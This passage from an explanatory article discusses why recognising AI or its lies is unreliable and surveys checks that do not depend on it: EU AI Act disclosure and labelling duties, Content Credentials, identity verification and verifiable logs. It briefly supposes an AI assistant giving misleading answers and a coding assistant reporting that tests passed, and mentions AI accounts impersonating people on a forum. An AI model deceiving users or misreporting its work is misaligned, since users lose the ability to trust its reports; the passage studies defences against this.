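A second check can also help. If another moderator with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged accounts, and the two moderators' mistakes were independent, about 77% of the accounts they both flagged would be AI. But two people who have read the same list of tells will probably make the same mistakes, such as flagging a person who writes unusually formal English.

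Accusations that a known AI is being misleading are also unreliable when misleading answers are rare. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) notes that experiments on lying nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only one in ten of an assistant's answers were misleading, a user who judged lies and truths with the average accuracy rates from Bond and DePaulo's analysis would be right in about 12% of their accusations.

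### Checks that don't depend on spotting the AI

Because recognition of AI is unreliable and its reliability changes, some safeguards, such as a legal duty to disclose, don't depend on it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design chatbots so that people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. People who publish deepfakes must label them. People who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it too, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

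These duties apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The exception therefore depends on whether such a person would recognise the system as an AI. As people learn to recognise a system, the exception could cover more of its uses, although inexperienced users would still be fooled. Telling everyone is the safer option for a provider.

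A duty to disclose AI use works only if people comply. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich experiment had broken a Reddit rule against misleading impersonation, and fraudsters have even less reason to obey such rules than researchers do. The duty is more useful for regulating companies that have a reputation and assets to lose, and these companies run many of the chatbots people encounter.

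Provenance records document where a file came from. Under the industry standard Content Credentials, for example, a camera or an editing program can attach a digitally signed history to a photograph. A valid signature is much stronger evidence than anyone's impression of the picture, and it doesn't weaken as image generators improve. But most files have no such record, and a missing record doesn't show whether AI was involved. Copied text usually carries no history. A writer's drafts and notes can serve a similar purpose, as they did when prize organisers cleared Nazir and Kundizeza.

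Identity verification can establish that a real person is responsible for an account, which would make it harder to run 34 invented people on one forum. Bank customers can already protect themselves by hanging up and calling the bank's published number. But a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answers. Verification also takes away people's anonymity unless the system is designed to protect it, and some people discuss things online that they would never say under their own names.

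None of these checks reveals whether a known AI is telling the truth. The festival players knew that both chatbots were AI, and a correctly labelled answer can still be false. Users need evidence about the claim itself. Someone whose coding assistant reports that a program passed its tests can rerun them, or look at a log that the assistant has no permission to change. This doesn't require any skill at reading AI prose, but it works only for claims that somebody can check with reasonable time and expense. Medical or financial advice may take an expert hours to verify, and users often turn to an AI to avoid paying for those hours.
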